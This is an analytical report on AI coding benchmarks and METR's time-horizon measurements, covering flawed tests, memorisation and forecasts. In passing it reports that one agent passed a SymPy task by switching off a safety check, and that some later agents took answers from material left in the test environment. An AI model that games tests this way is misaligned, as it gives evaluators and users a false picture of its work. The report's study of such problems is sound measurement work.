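OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which had 731 public tasks, as a replacement. It remained a useful test of the best models for about eight months. In October 2026 Dan and colleagues released the repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. Claude Opus 5 resolved all but four of 642 tasks (99.4%) in Claude Code. Fable 5.1 resolved 99.1%, also in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 96.9% in Codex.

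These results can't be compared with scores on the original SWE-bench Pro, because the repairs raised scores. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. In one task, a hidden test expected an application's name without the ending ".app", a requirement the instructions never mentioned. No agent had solved the task before the repair, and all five systems tested on it solved it afterwards.

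Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, partly by looking for tasks that several model families had failed. Opus 5 solved 98.0% of them, while Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, solved 52.9%. The hard set still separates weaker models from strong ones but, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, it does not separate the top four from each other. They also point out that the tasks and their fixes were public before the models were trained. Blocking internet access during the test stops an agent from looking up a fix, but the agent can still use one it has memorised.

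### METR's time horizon

A percentage can't go above 100, so a test can't show further progress once models can solve all its tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this scale, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time.

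METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

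where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's first set of estimates put the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a little under half an hour. Its revised estimates, published in January (METR, 2026), put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released four months after the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, at 60 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. By March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

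The time horizon rose from one hour to 12 in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, doubling about every 3.3 months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would mean a doubling every five months at the low end and every two at the high end. METR's fits, which use more models, give a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 had been about seven months.

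The scale may have no upper limit, but METR can measure only as far as its tasks allow. In January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of them. In May it added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore the last reasonably usable one on the old tasks.

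On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and the doubling time on the earlier plot was about four months. Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

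METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

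Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem, which is that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was near the top of the easier range. If Fithian is right, that range may have helped earlier models more than later ones, and the growth since October 2024 is more impressive than the growth before it.

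Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's tasks are too tidy. He compared horizons at 80% reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work, and found the METR-style horizons 33 and 41 times longer. He estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of model capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. METR accepts the basic point, since its tasks have clear success criteria and need little background knowledge. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is a reason not to treat a doubling time from METR's tasks as a doubling time for software work in general.

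### What forecasters expected

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted SWE-bench Verified scores for the beginning of 2026. It used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating (a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer), and that rating to predict its benchmark score. The forecast was 87% for the best agents and 54% for agents with little effort spent on the scaffold.

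The best reported score at that time was 80.9%, so the first forecast was about 6 points too high. Models passed 87% by July 2026 at the latest. If mini-SWE-agent counts as little effort, the second forecast was more than 20 points too low, since the actual figure was about 76%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer. They expected good scaffolding to add 33 points, but by early 2026 it added about 4.

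*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Its trend required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%, as Aaron Staley pointed out in a comment on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The best score was still 80.9% in late February 2026, so the forecast was at least half a year early.

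Forecasts of the time horizon, by contrast, have been too low. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, she said her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

In November 2024 the hosts of Latent Space asked Schluntz what it would take to reach 92% on SWE-bench Verified, roughly what models then scored on an older, easier coding test. He gave no date, but talked about the remaining failures and the lack of image input, and wanted someone to check how many of the 500 tasks at least one submission had solved. He thought the rest might be impossible or "just really hard". One host was sure there were still tasks that no agent could solve.

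By September 2026, ten models had scored 92% or more in Vals AI's test using only a command line, so scores this high did not require better scaffolding or an image tool. Opus 5 had solved 485 of the 500 tasks, including all three that reviewers had rated as taking more than four hours.

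## Audits of what a passing score means

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found at least 82 tasks whose tests or descriptions can make correct work fail. By that count, Opus 5 passed more tasks than it should have been able to. Other researchers have found wrong patches (code changes) that pass the tests, and signs that models remember some of the answers. These problems affect the 2024 score and later scores differently.

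### Correct work that fails

OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16.4% of the benchmark, so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

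In 49 of the 82, the tests depend on details missing from the issue. One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to show type hints in diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests cover behaviour outside the description. For example, one change to the algebra library SymPy resolved three issues, but the task describes only one of them. The remaining seven had various faults.

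If no model could pass a flawed task, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Opus 5 scored 97%, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page. Even if only 5% were flawed, the ceiling would be 95%. One possible explanation for scores this high is that the models had memorised answers.

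But a model can pass a flawed test without having seen the answer. OpenAI's sample included any task that o3 solved inconsistently, so o3 may have passed some of them many times. A model might guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code, or repair the SymPy function thoroughly enough to fix all three bugs.

General knowledge of the software can also help. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires an option called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this option around version 4.1, a detail of Django's release history that an experienced Django developer might also know.

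Faults of this kind make the 2024 score too low. If the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed all 82 flawed tasks, it solved 245 of the other 418, or 59%. Its score on those 418 was lower if it passed any of the flawed tasks.

### Wrong patches that pass

Weak tests inflate scores. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the maintainers changed along with their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that other files test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the available test files on the passing patches of three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

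Wang and colleagues then looked for errors the full set of tests had missed. They had a language model write tests on which an agent's patch and the maintainers' patch would behave differently, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not specify enough.

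One of the wrong patches was for a SymPy bug in which a safety check rejected valid points. The agent switched the check off in that situation, which also let invalid points through. Counting only definite errors, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates scores by about 6 points.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rescored Anthropic's own entry. The researchers used a language model to write extra tests, which exposed 26 tasks whose original tests were inadequate. They also corrected the program that reads results from the test logs. Across the leaderboard, they found 169 wrong patches that had counted as passing. Anthropic's entry lost only four tasks and stayed in ninth place.

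The table shows both rechecks for the two agents that used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost the same prompt.

| Agent | Recheck | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-tool scaffold | Extra tests, corrected log reading | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| OpenHands | Extra tests, corrected log reading | 53.0% | 51.8% |
| OpenHands | All the project's own tests | 53.0% | 49.2% |

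The two methods catch different errors, so neither fully corrects the score. If 11% of Anthropic's 245 passing patches were wrong, the model's true score would be about 44%. Weak tests raise the score and over-strict tests lower it, so their effects on the 49% may partly cancel out.

### What models remember

To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's solution and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. All three models could reproduce fixes or details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to give the exact change, and Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. This is good evidence that the models had seen some answers, but not of how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall.

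*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models could name the file that needed changing when given only the issue and the project's name. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified but 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Those projects included NumPy and PyTorch, which are also very well known, so fame alone probably does not explain the gap. The models may still know SWE-bench's 12 projects unusually well without remembering the particular tasks.

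Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect on scores. They disguised the projects by changing names, reordering code and rewording the issues, while leaving the bugs in place. The scores of four models in mini-SWE-agent fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Changing the names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issues had little effect. They tested the model with the largest drop only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

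Strange names might make code harder to follow even for a model that had never seen it. As a control, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 (17.3%) with or without the disguise. This supports their view that the models were relying on familiarity. But with so few tasks, the control could have missed a drop of several points.

Newer models may depend less on having seen the answers. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed the tasks whose fixes were probably in each model's training data. Resolved rates fell by 40% in relative terms for systems from 2023, but by only 5% for those from 2025. The remaining tasks are unusual, however. Most of the benchmark's fixes are older than the models, so a fix is missing from recent code mainly when developers have since replaced it.

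Chen and colleagues' results point the same way, since DeepSeek V4 Flash, the highest-scoring of their four models, lost the fewest points. The two studies cast doubt on OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training, at least as an explanation for most of the improvement.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

METR (2026) compared the automated grades with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. The patches came from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not the upgraded version, and from four later models.

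The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some objections were to style, but other patches did not fix the issue or broke other code.

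If the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was similar, maintainers would have accepted its work on roughly a quarter of the tasks. But the maintainers judged only first drafts. Unlike human contributors, these agents could not revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems.

Acceptance also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores. METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when the analysis includes only the best models of their time.

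In a small side check, METR found that the tests had rejected valid patches on only one of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit because OpenAI counted tasks on which correct work could fail, whereas METR looked at patches that had failed, many of which were wrong.

### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later found similar faults in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation.

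The repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, is the best available reply to the critics. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours checking tasks that automated audits had flagged. In 141 of the 480 tasks that the project repaired or discarded, the main fault was that the tests checked for a requirement missing from the instructions. Whenever the engineers changed an instruction, a colleague who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone.

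Top scores still reached 99.4% with internet access blocked. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repairs, every system they tried had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The unfair tests had therefore understated what the models could do. Models may still have memorised answers during training, but they no longer need to pass unfair tests to score near 100%.

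### Which doubts apply to the 2024 score

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably trained on many of the fixes. Wu and colleagues found 78.9% of them in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models. The collection ends in September 2023, seven months before the model's training cutoff. The original SWE-bench, which contains the same tasks, had also been public since 2023.

In Chen and colleagues' study, two models that scored close to 49%, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 8 and 11 points when the projects were disguised. A similar loss would put the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 40%. Claude's loss could have been smaller, because the other two models are newer and the tasks had more chances to enter their training data.

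Other doubts apply only to later models. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended, so only later models could have learned which 500 tasks it contains. They could also have trained on the solutions that leaderboard entrants made public. Some later agents found answers in material left in the test environment, and evaluators have since blocked access to it. Only scores above about 84% raise the question of how a model passed so many flawed tests.

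### What the test leaves out

All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are in Python, and scores can be much lower on projects other than the 12 it covers. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested agents on newer issues, most of them from projects outside SWE-bench, and the best agent solved 19.25%. Contamination and the choice of tasks may each explain part of the difference. When OpenAI filtered the original SWE-bench, the change in tasks alone doubled GPT-4o's score.

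The filtering also removed many unclear requests, which are common in real work. An agent on SWE-bench gets one written description and cannot ask anyone about it. For the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not judge, a developer could have asked the user what the software should do. They want coding agents to learn to ask such questions too.

The tasks are also small. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), more than 80% of them require changes to only one file. GPT-5 opened a single file in 54% of the tasks it solved, and three or fewer in 88%. Because so few tasks are long, the benchmark measures almost nothing about performance on projects that take weeks, in which developers have to choose a design and keep working with it as the requirements change.
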